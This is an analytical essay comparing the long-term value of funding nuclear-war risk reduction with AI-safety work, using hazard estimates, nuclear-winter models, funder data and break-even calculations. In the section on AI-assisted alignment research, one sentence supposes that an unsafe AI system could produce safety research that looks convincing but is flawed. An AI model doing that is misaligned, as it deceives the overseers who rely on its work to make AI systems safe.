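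The forecasts behind all of these medians vary widely. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that someone in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon within a month, and the highest answer was four million times the lowest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites this case as background to its own study. In three workshops held in 2024, 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts considered hypothetical crises in 2029 that began with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of each further step, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. Their answers also varied enormously, which the study attributes mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate and only secondarily to the weaknesses of forecasting.

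For a war large enough to affect the long-term future, a reasonable range for *h* is 0.05% to 0.5%. The worked example uses a figure at the top of that range, which fits a war with more than 100 detonations. For a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, 0.1% to 0.25% seems closer to what specialists believe. The false-alarm model gives a higher figure, but it deserves less weight because its inputs depend so heavily on uniform priors.

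### After New START

Most of these estimates were made before New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed each side at most 1,550 deployed warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

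China has refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller. The Los Angeles Times puts it at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. Fox News, in *No limits, no inspections* (2026), gives a projection of about 1,000 by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, which each deploy about 1,700.

In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to the Korea Times article *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

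It is hard to say how much this changes *h*. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, respondents with higher forecasts often mentioned the weakening of arms control, so some had probably already allowed for it. The median respondent did not expect summits between adversaries to make any difference. The end of the treaty may affect *L* more, because both countries can now move warheads from storage onto missiles and bombers, and a war could then begin with more weapons ready to fire. On balance, this is a reason to prefer the upper half of the range for *h*, but not to go above the range.

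### How a war could damage the long-term future

The loss given war covers extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a recovery that leaves institutions or values permanently worse. If we treat these as separate outcomes, then:

*L* = chance of extinction + (chance of collapse × chance of no recovery) + (chance of lasting political damage × fraction of value lost)

The immediate effects of the explosions would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Blast and fire would destroy only a small part of the world's land area, and airbursts, which planners prefer for attacking cities and industry, leave little lethal fallout on the ground. Hunger is the more serious threat to distant countries. Burning cities could cause a *nuclear winter*, in which soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight for years, cools the planet and ruins harvests.

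In 2022, Xia and colleagues modelled how soot from a nuclear war would affect the food supply. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could supply about 2,380 kilocalories per person per day in the second year, assuming that people shared food equally, wasted none at home and ate whatever animal feed they could. With 150 million tonnes, the supply would fall to about 1,080, which is too little to keep everyone alive. A straight line between the two results puts a supply of 1,910 kilocalories at about 84 million tonnes.

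The main dispute is about how much soot a given war would produce. Vasco Grilo, who has done contract work for a charity that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, adjusted two research groups' results to make them comparable. He obtained about 2,150 tonnes of stratospheric soot per kiloton of explosive yield from the work of Toon and colleagues, and about 31.5 tonnes from that of Reisner and colleagues, a 68-fold difference. He estimated that a warhead used on a city would have an average yield of 121 kilotons. About 320 such warheads would be enough to put 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere at the higher rate, but it would take about 22,000 at the lower rate, which is more than exist in the world.

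Sceptics about nuclear winter point out that military planners would not choose targets to burn as much material as possible, and that modern city centres contain more steel and concrete than Hiroshima did. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear winter scepticism* accepted both points but thought they changed less than they seemed to, because American suburbs are still mostly wooden and contain most of the country's building mass, and people have much more floor space than in 1945. The commenter added that cutting the number of warheads would reduce soot less than proportionally, because attackers with fewer weapons would use them on denser areas with more to burn.

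The amount of soot a nuclear war would produce greatly affects the number of deaths but has less effect on *L*. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot, Xia and colleagues found that Australia would produce 24% more food from its main crops and fisheries than in a normal year. Unequal sharing of food would make famine much worse in poor countries but would also make extinction less likely. If the world had only 1,000 kilocalories per person per day, everyone would starve under equal sharing, but because sharing would be unequal, some people would have enough.

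### The exchange between Grilo and Shulman

In an online essay, Grilo estimated the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050 at about 6 in a trillion. This is the geometric mean of two estimates, which lies halfway between them in orders of magnitude. He got the first, about 5.5 in 10 billion, by multiplying a 1.31% annual chance of a nuclear detonation in war, a 4.22% chance that it would lead to a world without enough food, and a one in a million chance that such a shortage would kill everyone. He based the second, about 6 in 100 trillion, on the death tolls of past wars.

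The first two numbers are not unusual. Together they put the annual chance of a global food shortage at about 0.055%, close to the superforecasters' figures for a war that kills many millions. The result is so low mainly because of the third number. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a one in a million chance of extinction each year. One commenter objected that this is the risk for a species in general, not for one that is short of food. Grilo replied that modern humans are so much better protected than other mammals that a severe food shortage would only raise their risk to that of a typical mammal species. This guess about humans, based on other animals, can't support such a precise figure.

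Another commenter thought that any model that gave such a low risk was probably wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the annual risk is above 0.001%, then the average risk is at least one in a million, even if the risk is otherwise close to zero. The commenter recalled that models of mortgage-backed securities had made the defaults of the financial crisis look practically impossible. Grilo answered that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had implied an extinction risk of about 3.6 in a million a year, so for them to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. The commenter did not find that surprising, because when the modelled risk is tiny, nearly all of the real risk can come from things outside the model.

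The commenter is right about averaging, since a decision should reflect the ordinary average of the possible risks. Using that average for Grilo's two estimates, instead of the geometric mean, would raise his result 47-fold, but the result would still be under 3 in 10 billion. Direct extinction could therefore matter for *L* only if his model is badly wrong.

Carl Shulman largely agrees with Grilo about direct extinction. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) had already called it very unlikely with current arsenals, but warned that future arsenals could be much larger and that countries might use biological weapons and drone swarms alongside nuclear weapons. In his reply to Grilo, he called Ord's estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war too high.

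Shulman disagreed about the other effects of a war. He thought most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons was indirect. War could end international cooperation and destroy liberal institutions that might not develop again. It could also lead a country to release a hidden biological arsenal just when defences against it had collapsed. His main example was a war between Russia and NATO that wrecked the Western economies and their semiconductor supply chains. China would then dominate the world as powerful AI arrived, which he thought would substantially change the chance of permanent totalitarian rule. This argument does not depend on a severe nuclear winter.

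Grilo accepted that these effects were relevant but doubted their size. He wrote that he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war causing an AI-enabled lock-in this century was below one in 100 million. He also thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the projects that best prevented famine and death were also the best protection against totalitarianism, so someone worried about permanent dictatorship should probably work directly on preventing it. He added that AI has indirect effects too, and he thought it was 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction in a given year. Shulman answered that this comparison was still misleading, because direct extinction makes up a much larger share of the total existential risk from AI than of the total from nuclear war.

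Shulman gave no number for the indirect harm, but he had previously favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI at the margin, and recent progress in AI tended to lower that ratio. He thought that an exceptionally effective way to prevent nuclear war would greatly benefit future generations, but that such opportunities were extremely scarce. He would value measures to feed people in neutral countries mainly for the lives they save now.

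Shulman has the stronger argument about what to measure. A war that destroyed several of the world's leading countries would change who shaped the following centuries, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a forecast of extinction. But Grilo is right that nobody has shown how likely a permanent change is. The new world powers might or might not govern worse, and their institutions might last only for decades.

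### Converting published figures into a loss given war

Published sources usually give the total existential risk from nuclear war over some period. To find *L*, divide that total by the chance of at least one war in the same period. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers a hundred years. With *h* at 0.5%, the chance of war over a century is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39.4%, so:

*L* = 0.1% / 39.4% ≈ 0.25%

This is about a fortieth of the 10% in the worked example, so the break-even multiplier rises about fortyfold. With *p* still at 10%, it goes from 45 to about 1,770 if transformative AI is five years away, from 15 to about 600 at 15 years, and from 5 to about 200 at 50 years. (Spreading Ord's risk evenly over the century gave 740 for 15 years. The figure here is lower because a constant annual hazard makes the first war more likely to come early in the century than late.)

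Ord's figure implies a higher *L* when *h* is lower, about 1% if *h* is 0.1% and about 2% if *h* is 0.05%. For a 15-year timeline, the multiplier rises only from about 600 to between 700 and 730, because the lower *h* and the higher *L* almost cancel. Combining the 0.25% from this calculation with a lower *h* from another source would count the low chance of war twice.

The 2022 tournament allows a similar calculation, but only for extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction risk of 3.6 in a million a year by their annual chance of a war that kills at least 10% of humanity gives about 0.6%. They seem to have thought that about one such war in 180 would kill everyone.

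Ord has explained that he arrived at his own figure by assuming that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction and that humanity would recover in 90% of cases. Direct extinction and collapse without recovery therefore contribute equally. With *h* at 0.5%, each adds about 0.13% to *L*. He did not include the ways nuclear war, or being on the brink of it, could increase other existential risks.

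Anyone who agrees with Shulman should therefore lower the part of Ord's estimate that comes from extinction and add something for the indirect harm. The addition could easily be larger than the reduction. If a major nuclear war raised the chance of permanently bad government by five percentage points, and such a government would destroy half of the future's value, that alone would add 2.5 percentage points to *L*, ten times Ord's entire figure. These two inputs are illustrative, but hard to rule out. Some published estimates are higher still. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* reports that two models by Denkenberger and colleagues put the loss from a full-scale war at 24% and 7%, and considers both too high.

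Some of this harm would come through AI, if the survivors built it under worse governments. Including that harm in *L* and also raising the AI catastrophe risk *p* to account for it would count it twice.

Since the return on nuclear work is proportional to *L*, someone who is unsure of *L* should use the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that *L* is 10%, and that it is otherwise practically zero, should use 1%. Even a 1% chance of the higher value would give 0.1%. To defend a figure much lower than 0.1%, one has to be more than 99% sure that Shulman's argument fails.

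The next table gives the break-even multiplier for a 15-year timeline with *p* at 10%, rounded because the inputs are so rough.

| | *L* = 10% | *L* = 1% | *L* = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.5% | 15 | 150 | 600 |
| *h* = 0.25% | 30 | 300 | 1,200 |
| *h* = 0.05% | 150 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

The multiplier changes about tenfold across the full reasonable range of *h*, about ninefold as the timeline shortens from 50 years to five, and fortyfold as *L* falls from 10% to 0.25%. Both values of *L* have serious defenders. With Grilo's extinction figure alone, the multiplier would be above a billion, and no timeline could make nuclear work a good way to protect the long-term future.

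A middle estimate might take *h* as 0.25% and *L* as 1%, which gives a multiplier of about 300 on a 15-year timeline. Ending nuclear danger until transformative AI arrives would then be worth as much as removing 1/300 of the AI risk. For nuclear work to compete at a multiplier near 15, a major war would have to destroy around a tenth of the future's value on average, and nearly all of that loss would have to come from changes to the survivors' institutions and values.

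## Estimating what more effort achieves in each field

Even with a break-even multiplier of 300, nuclear work could be the better choice if a unit of effort reduces nuclear risk by enough. That depends on *f* and *g*, the shares of nuclear risk and AI risk that the unit removes, and we cannot infer either from the size of the risk. The next million dollars can do more good against a smaller risk where a cheap and obvious measure lacks funding than against a huge one where thousands of people are already doing everything that seems useful, or where nobody knows what would help.

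### How returns fall as a field grows

People tend to pick the most promising projects first, so later money in the same field buys less. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, proposed a rule for how quickly this happens. In an area with many different problems, he argued, the benefit *B* grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources *R* that people have put in:

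*B* = *a*·ln(*R*) + constant

Here *a* measures how productive the field is. The slope of the curve is *a*/*R*, so the benefit of one more dollar is inversely proportional to *R*, the total effort so far. Each doubling of effort produces the same improvement but costs twice as much as the previous doubling.

One piece of evidence for the rule is that American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, though this may have other causes. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the rule predicts at the very start of a field's life and lower near the end. He cites a count of leading researchers that fitted a logarithm in mature fields but a square root in young ones. Returns fall more slowly under a square root than under a logarithm, and four times the effort gives twice the output.

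Suppose one field has received $100 million so far and another $1 billion, and that doubling total effort in either field removes 5% of the risk. The next million dollars removes about 0.072% of the risk in the smaller field and 0.0072% in the larger, a tenfold difference because the larger field has received ten times as much money. This advantage shrinks as the smaller field grows. After it receives another $400 million, its next million removes only about twice as much of the risk as a million added to the larger field's $1 billion.

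If the smaller field is nuclear work and the larger is AI safety, *f*/*g* is 10. That is not enough even at a multiplier of 15, which took generous figures for the nuclear danger and a 15-year timeline. To reach 300 through neglect alone, the nuclear field would have to have received only about $3.3 million in its whole history. A doubling of effort may of course achieve more in one field than in the other. Writing *k* for the share of risk that a doubling removes, the ratio becomes:

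*f*/*g* = (*k* for nuclear ÷ *k* for AI) × (total AI effort ÷ total nuclear effort)

How to count total effort depends on how long the work stays useful. A crop trial or a mathematical result can be useful decades later, so past research belongs in the total. Diplomatic contacts lapse when the diplomats retire, so spending over the last few years is a better measure of effort for that kind of work.

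### What nuclear work can change

Nuclear work can serve at least eight aims. Two concern the long-term future. The work can block direct routes to permanent harm, such as a nuclear winter that ends civilisation, and indirect routes, such as a war that changes which countries dominate the world. A third aim is to protect people alive now and in the next few decades. The other five help other causes. People who work on nuclear policy can build skills they later use on AI, give their allies credibility with officials, draw lessons from past arms races, attract new specialists to related causes, and correct bad habits of analysis.

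In a comparison of long-term value, *f* should include only the two long-term aims. The side benefits may be real, but nuclear risk work is probably not the best preparation for working on AI, and someone who wants those benefits might get better training in cybersecurity or AI policy.

Michael Aird and Will Aldred divided the practical work differently in Rethink Priorities' *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons*. They separated lowering the odds of war from changing how a war plays out, and both from helping people survive and recover. (A fourth category covers field-building and other indirect work.) They tentatively ranked lowering the odds as the least promising of the four at the margin, though they still saw good projects there. Their ratings for some of the goals in that category show why it is difficult:

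| Goal | Effect on nuclear risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete nuclear disarmament | Major reduction | Almost impossible without radical change in the world |
| Fewer wars involving nuclear-armed states | Major reduction | Hard |
| Fewer nuclear accidents | Major reduction | Moderately hard |
| Hotlines between all nuclear powers | Moderate reduction | Moderately hard |
| Partial disarmament | Moderate reduction | Hard |
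| Less inflammatory rhetoric from heads of state | Small reduction | Very hard |

These are quick judgements. Aird and Aldred did especially little research on accidents and hotlines, and they wrote most of the post before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

They also warned that sensible-looking nuclear work can backfire, because deterrence depends on fear. Leaders who expect a war to stay small may be more willing to start one. The estimate of *f* has to include the chance of backfiring. A project with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1% has an *f* of only 0.2%.

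### The evidence that nuclear philanthropy works

The best-known successes are in prevention. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, credits nuclear experts outside government with contributing to New START, the nuclear deal with Iran and the Nuclear Security Summits, where world leaders discussed how to keep nuclear material safe. Governments negotiated all of these. Donors need to know how much more likely outside work made them, which can't be judged from a list of successes. New START has since expired, and by 2022 Toma already thought a revival of the Iran deal was unlikely.

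Suppose that a $10 million campaign raised the chance of a treaty by five percentage points, and that the treaty would lower the annual nuclear hazard by 10%. The campaign would then lower the hazard by 0.5% in expectation, or 0.05% per million dollars, for as long as the treaty lasted. All three inputs are invented, but they are reasonably favorable to the campaign.

Donors may achieve more when they persuade a government to pay. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published a guide called *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*. It includes a review by Matthew Gentzel of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Gentzel cites the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. He thinks it shows how philanthropists can achieve a great deal by drawing attention to a neglected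 problem early and leaving governments to fund the rest of the work.

The most careful evaluation of recent grants is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which covers the last three years of the foundation's nuclear programme. The evaluators interviewed 68 people over 20 months. They found good progress in keeping the field's main organisations going. Nearly half of the ten grantees in that area had secured some replacement funding. Progress was mixed in bringing in new people. It was weaker in managing the security risks of nuclear power and in challenging the theory of deterrence, which grantees and experts said had not fundamentally changed.

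None of these outcomes is a change in the chance of war, so even a funder with decades of experience and a budget for evaluation had no measurement from which to calculate *f*. Two or three years is too short to expect such a change, and a foundation could do excellent work while the world became more dangerous for other reasons.

There is even less evidence for work on limiting a nuclear war once it has begun. The Founders Pledge guide calls this work "right of boom", meaning after the first explosion. It includes ways for enemies to communicate during the war and agree to stop. The case for it rests mainly on the guide's claim that damage rises faster than the size of the war. If a war with 1,000 warheads does more than ten times the harm of a war with 100, stopping at 100 avoids more than nine-tenths of the harm. Nobody has tested these measures in a nuclear war, and the guide says that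 we often don't know what would work and have no way of finding out.

Recovery work has the advantage that researchers can test parts of it in peacetime, for example by growing a crop in the cold or checking how quickly a factory could switch to making food. However, its value for the long-term future depends on the share of the loss given war, *L*, that it removes, and the number of lives it saves may be a poor measure of that share. Suppose that 20% of *L* comes from famine and the rest from political damage, as Carl Shulman's argument in the exchange with Vasco Grilo would suggest. A food programme that removes a tenth of the harm from famine then has an *f* of 2%. A project that makes war a tenth less likely has an *f* of 10%, because it reduces both kinds of harm.

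### Who pays for nuclear work

According to Toma, private donors spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation, which had supported the field for four decades. In 2021 the foundation announced it would leave the field after a final round of roughly $30 million, and the programme ended in 2024. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* traces the decision to the programme's midpoint review, which the foundation carried out for each of its large, time-limited programmes.

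Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year, since Longview planned to give about $10 million. The Founders Pledge guide puts the total after the exit at about $30 million a year, close to her figure for the other donors alone. Toma worried more about losing people than money. She predicted a possibly irreversible brain drain, because experts who leave for other careers may not return when funding recovers. MacArthur closed several programmes in those years, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy that the nuclear field was struggling most because it had so few other funders.

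A smaller field should offer higher returns, but how much higher depends on whose spending we count. If we count only philanthropy and treat effort as an annual flow, a fall from $47 million to $32 million raises the value of the next dollar by 47%. If we also count government spending of, say, $4 billion a year on work that lowers nuclear risk, the same fall in philanthropy raises it by less than half a percent.

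How much government spending to count depends on how closely government work resembles what donors pay for. A foundation that pays for one more expert on arms-control verification adds to work governments already fund. Toma argues that private money also supports independent critics, whom governments have little reason to pay for, and for that work the smaller total, which excludes government spending, is more relevant.

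Spending on nuclear weapons should not count as risk reduction. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that nine countries spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, including $69.2 billion by the United States (TAG24, *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new "arms race," experts warn*, 2026). Some of that money pays for locks and warning systems that prevent accidents, but much of it goes to new missiles.

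Most philanthropic money in the field goes to prevention, and Founders Pledge describes work on limiting war damage as severely neglected, "possibly for ideological reasons". The MacArthur evaluation partly supports this explanation, because it found that most of the field's main organisations concentrate on arms control and disarmament. People who joined the field to abolish nuclear weapons may see planning for a nuclear war as accepting one. Others, according to the guide, have assumed that nothing could help. James Scouras, an expert on nuclear risk who reviewed the guide, attributes the neglect to misplaced confidence in deterrence.

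Food resilience seems to be even more neglected. In the discussion under Rockwell (2023), in *Nuclear safety/security*, David Denkenberger agreed that the nuclear field as a whole is less neglected than AI safety, but said that preparing for a loss of sunlight is much more neglected. He therefore considers it competitive with AI safety at the margin, although he thinks AI safety should receive more money in total. The logarithmic rule supports this reasoning, but a large multiplier can outweigh the difference in neglectedness. If doubling effort removed the same share of risk in both fields and the multiplier were 300, food resilience would need to have received 1/300 as much effort as AI safety to match it at the margin.

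### How large the AI risk is

Estimates of the AI catastrophe risk *p* differ even more than those of the nuclear hazard, and they affect the standard *f*/*g* has to meet. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* collected several as of 2022. In one survey, experts gave human-level machine intelligence an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In another, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The table also lists Ord's 10% and the report's own guess of 50%.

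| AI catastrophe risk (*p*) | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|
| 5% | 140 |
| 10% | 300 |
| 18% | 600 |
| 50% | 2,700 |

The table assumes a 15-year timeline, an annual nuclear hazard of 0.25% and a loss given war of 1%. The estimates of *p* do not all refer to the same event. An outcome can be extremely bad without being permanent, and Ord's 10% includes the possibility that transformative AI does not arrive this century. A few very high estimates also raise an average more than a median. These figures all predate the AI systems of the past four years, so they are better as a guide to the range of opinion than as current forecasts.

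As with *L*, someone who is unsure of *p* should use the average. If 5% and 50% seem equally likely, the average is 27.5% and the multiplier is about 1,000.

### What a year of AI safety work achieves

We can estimate *g* by dividing what a field achieves in a year by what it spends that year. In Cotton-Barratt's medical example, spending on medical research rises by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life.

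AI safety has no such record of results. Researchers can count papers or measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but nobody has observed the catastrophe rate that the work is supposed to lower. One starting point is the 2022 guess that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk from 50% to 49%, which removes 2% of the risk. If a year's work costs $200 million, *g* is 0.01% per million dollars, and if it costs $2 billion, *g* is 0.001%. The true cost depends on which work counts as alignment research. Work on making a commercial chatbot follow instructions may also make later systems safer, but a company's accounts won't show how much of it does.

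The next table shows the share of all nuclear danger before transformative AI that each year of nuclear philanthropy would have to remove to match AI safety work. We assume that donors spend $30 million a year on nuclear philanthropy and that a year of AI safety work removes 2% of AI risk.

| Annual cost of AI safety work | Multiplier of 15 | Multiplier of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 4.5% | 90% |
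| $2 billion | 0.45% | 9% |

The 90% figure is not credible, because donors have spent comparable sums year after year and the danger remains. The 0.45% figure is achievable. At 0.05% per million dollars, the hypothetical treaty campaign would achieve 1.5% with $30 million, more than three times what is needed, if donors could repeat it at the same rate and the treaty held until transformative AI arrived. With a multiplier of 300, the same campaign would fall short under either figure for AI safety.

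The entries depend as much on the 2% estimate as on the amount of money. A sceptic who thinks a year of current safety research removes only 0.2% of the risk should divide every entry by ten. It is reasonable to doubt that either field is making progress, but the comparison must apply the same standard of proof to both. It would be unfair to demand proof that a hotline has prevented a war while assuming that a research paper will make future AI systems safer.

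AI systems that do alignment research could raise or lower *g*. If they add a great deal of effort, then under the logarithmic rule one more human doing the same work achieves less. But they could also make each researcher more productive, and they make some jobs more valuable, such as choosing what to investigate and checking whether the answers are right. Checking may be the bottleneck, because an unsafe system could produce safety research that looks convincing but is flawed.

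### How the time left changes the value of AI safety work

Timelines also change *g*, which the simple model holds fixed. Safety research has its effect when transformative AI arrives, so the benefit of a donation depends on how much work the field will have done by then. If total effort grows by 25% a year, it will be about three times today's level in five years and 28 times in 15. Under the logarithmic rule, a million dollars given today then adds about nine times as much to the field's progress on arrival if transformative AI is five years away as if it is 15 years away. With growth of 10% a year, it adds 2.6 times as much.

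In a fast-growing field, somebody would therefore have done much of today's work later anyway. This strengthens the case for AI safety on short timelines and weakens it on longer ones. If AI safety grows quickly, *g* should be lower than the table assumes, so the table's 15-year multipliers overstate what nuclear work must achieve to match AI safety work.

The kind of safety work matters too. Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* weighs reasons for doing work early against reasons for doing it late. The main reason to wait, which he calls *nearsightedness*, is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that companies build another kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem without help. Ord thought it quite plausible that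 this made specific research in 2014 less than a tenth as valuable as it would be later.

Other work is better done early. Changing a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people use a skill for the rest of their careers. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, as new people recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended that people concentrate on building up the movement for about a decade and leave most of the specific research until afterwards.

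Ord's advice depends on his assumption that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the labour available grows by 20% a year, an hour of recruitment becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, which is close to his figure of a hundred. It becomes about 15 hours after 15 years and two and a half after five. On a five-year timeline, a few disappointing recruits could wipe out the gain. A shorter timeline also makes specific research more valuable, because researchers can study systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones.

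Ord gave one more reason to start early, which he called *serial depth*. Some research consists of steps that have to be completed in order. If a safety technique needs eight steps of a year each, more money won't finish it in five years unless someone finds a way to shorten the steps. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, and the examples he knew from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most, though that is a large part of a five-year timeline.

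Short timelines therefore affect *g* unevenly. They favour research that can produce results on current systems and people who already have the skills. They count against doctoral programmes, new institutions and long chains of theory, some of which may be worth almost nothing if transformative AI arrives in three years. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that this uncertainty should affect the whole community's portfolio of work. A community can support both three-year and fifteen-year projects more easily than one person choosing a career can.

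### How the time left changes the value of nuclear work

Nearsightedness is less of a problem for nuclear work. The missiles, the warning systems and the likely opponents already exist, so someone who improves a procedure this year is working on a danger people already face. There is little reason to wait for more information, and waiting leaves the hazard unchanged. Nuclear projects still differ considerably in how long they take to have an effect.

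Crisis procedures can be among the quickest nuclear risk measures to put in place. Two governments that want a hotline can agree on one without redesigning their forces, though Aird and Aldred rate hotlines between all nuclear powers as moderately hard to achieve. A hotline also helps only if officials answer it during a crisis. Unofficial talks between retired officials and experts can start sooner, but their effect depends on whether governments use the contacts when relations break down.

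Treaties take longer and depend more on politics. A donor can pay for preparatory research now, but it has no effect on the hazard until leaders want an agreement, and nobody can predict when they will. The research may still be worth paying for, because if leaders suddenly become willing to negotiate, a worked-out plan for inspections could save them a year or two. On a 15-year timeline, that would usefully extend the time the treaty is in effect.

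Some food research could become useful much sooner than the rest. A published plan for redirecting animal feed could help in a war next year if governments know about it and are willing to follow it. New crops or factory processes need several rounds of testing, and training farmers to use them adds more time. If transformative AI is close, the cheap early steps may therefore provide most of the benefit. This fits the logarithmic rule, under which the first million dollars spent in a field is far more valuable than the fiftieth.

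### What the funders do

Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) is the largest funder interested in both fields. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 forum discussion, recalled that it had investigated nuclear risk early on and kept it as a small focus. Other participants suggested why funders inspired by effective altruism might do this. Nuclear war seems less likely than AI to end humanity, and governments and universities have worked on it since the early Cold War. One participant added that safety advocates in California meet AI researchers at parties but have no such access to the American military, let alone the Chinese missile force.

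Longview Philanthropy gives more attention to nuclear risk. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* lists a Frontier AI Fund and a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, so donors can choose between them. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, focuses on catastrophic risks from emerging technology such as AI.

Founders Pledge supports both subjects from a single fund. Its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists ten grants worth $1.68 million. About $690,000, or 41%, went to projects mainly about nuclear weapons, including the fund's largest grant, $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war. The other 59% went to work related to AI, including its use in biology and a course that teaches arms-control negotiators about it. The fund's stated aim is to reduce competition between great powers, which makes every other catastrophic risk harder to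 manage, and it looks for projects that don't fit within narrower funds.

That division differs sharply from Shulman's view that the marginal dollar should favour AI by more than a hundred to one. Founders Pledge could still divide its grants this way without a much higher estimate of *L*, because a fund that gives under $2 million a year can look for a few exceptional projects, and an exceptional nuclear grant may have an *f* many times the average. The nuclear grants also benefit people alive today, whom Founders Pledge explicitly counts in its case for preventing large wars.

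Nuclear funders have also started to pool their money. In 2025, Founders Pledge, Longview, the Carnegie Corporation and the foundation PAX sapiens created the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and 12 projects received a total of $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). The low acceptance rate suggests that money is scarce, but it isn't evidence that the rejected projects were good. An employee of Founders Pledge had argued in the 2023 discussion that many good nuclear projects lacked funding.

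The Founders Pledge fund received $8.25 million in 2025, nearly five times what it granted. In early December it held about $7.5 million, most of which it planned to spend over the following quarters. A reserve makes sense for a fund that wants to respond quickly in a crisis, but if transformative AI is five years away, a nuclear project that starts a year late misses a fifth of the danger it could have reduced.

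## A published comparison, and what shorter timelines do to it

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with research on *resilient foods*, which people could produce with little or no sunlight after a nuclear war. Examples include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The paper concludes that extra money for these foods would probably help the long-term future more than extra money for AI safety. A break-even multiplier of 300 suggests the opposite.

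### How the model works

The model estimates what each dollar spent on the foods adds to the long-term future:

gain per dollar = (annual chance of a catastrophe × years the research stays useful × loss if it happens × share of that loss the foods prevent) / cost

Nobody knows any of these inputs precisely, so the comparison uses a *Monte Carlo* method. A computer picked a random value for each input from a range of possible values, calculated the result, and repeated this 32,000 times. One run might combine a 0.4% annual chance of war, ten useful years, a 20% loss and a $100 million programme that prevents a quarter of the loss. That programme would save 0.2% of the future's value, or 0.002% per million dollars. In the next run, war might be a tenth as likely. The results show how much the answer varies within the chosen ranges, but not whether the ranges are right.

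The paper has two versions of the ranges. The survey version combines David Denkenberger's estimates with answers from eight researchers who study global catastrophes. The expert version uses the estimates of one co-author, Anders Sandberg. The table gives the averages.

| Input (mean) | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss given war | 42% | 7% |
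| Share of that loss the foods prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years the research stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
| Annual chance of a 10% fall in world food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss from such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |

The chance of war in the survey version comes from the false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues, lowered to allow for 47 years without such a war. The expert version starts from 77 years without any nuclear war. Both versions lower the chance further for each future year that passes peacefully, so the averages are below today's chance of about 0.7% or slightly more.

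The paper also allows for the possibility that a good food plan makes war more likely or more destructive. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal, so leaders who expect people to survive might keep more weapons. The paper estimates that this effect would cancel about 1% of the benefit, and uses 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in the expert version.

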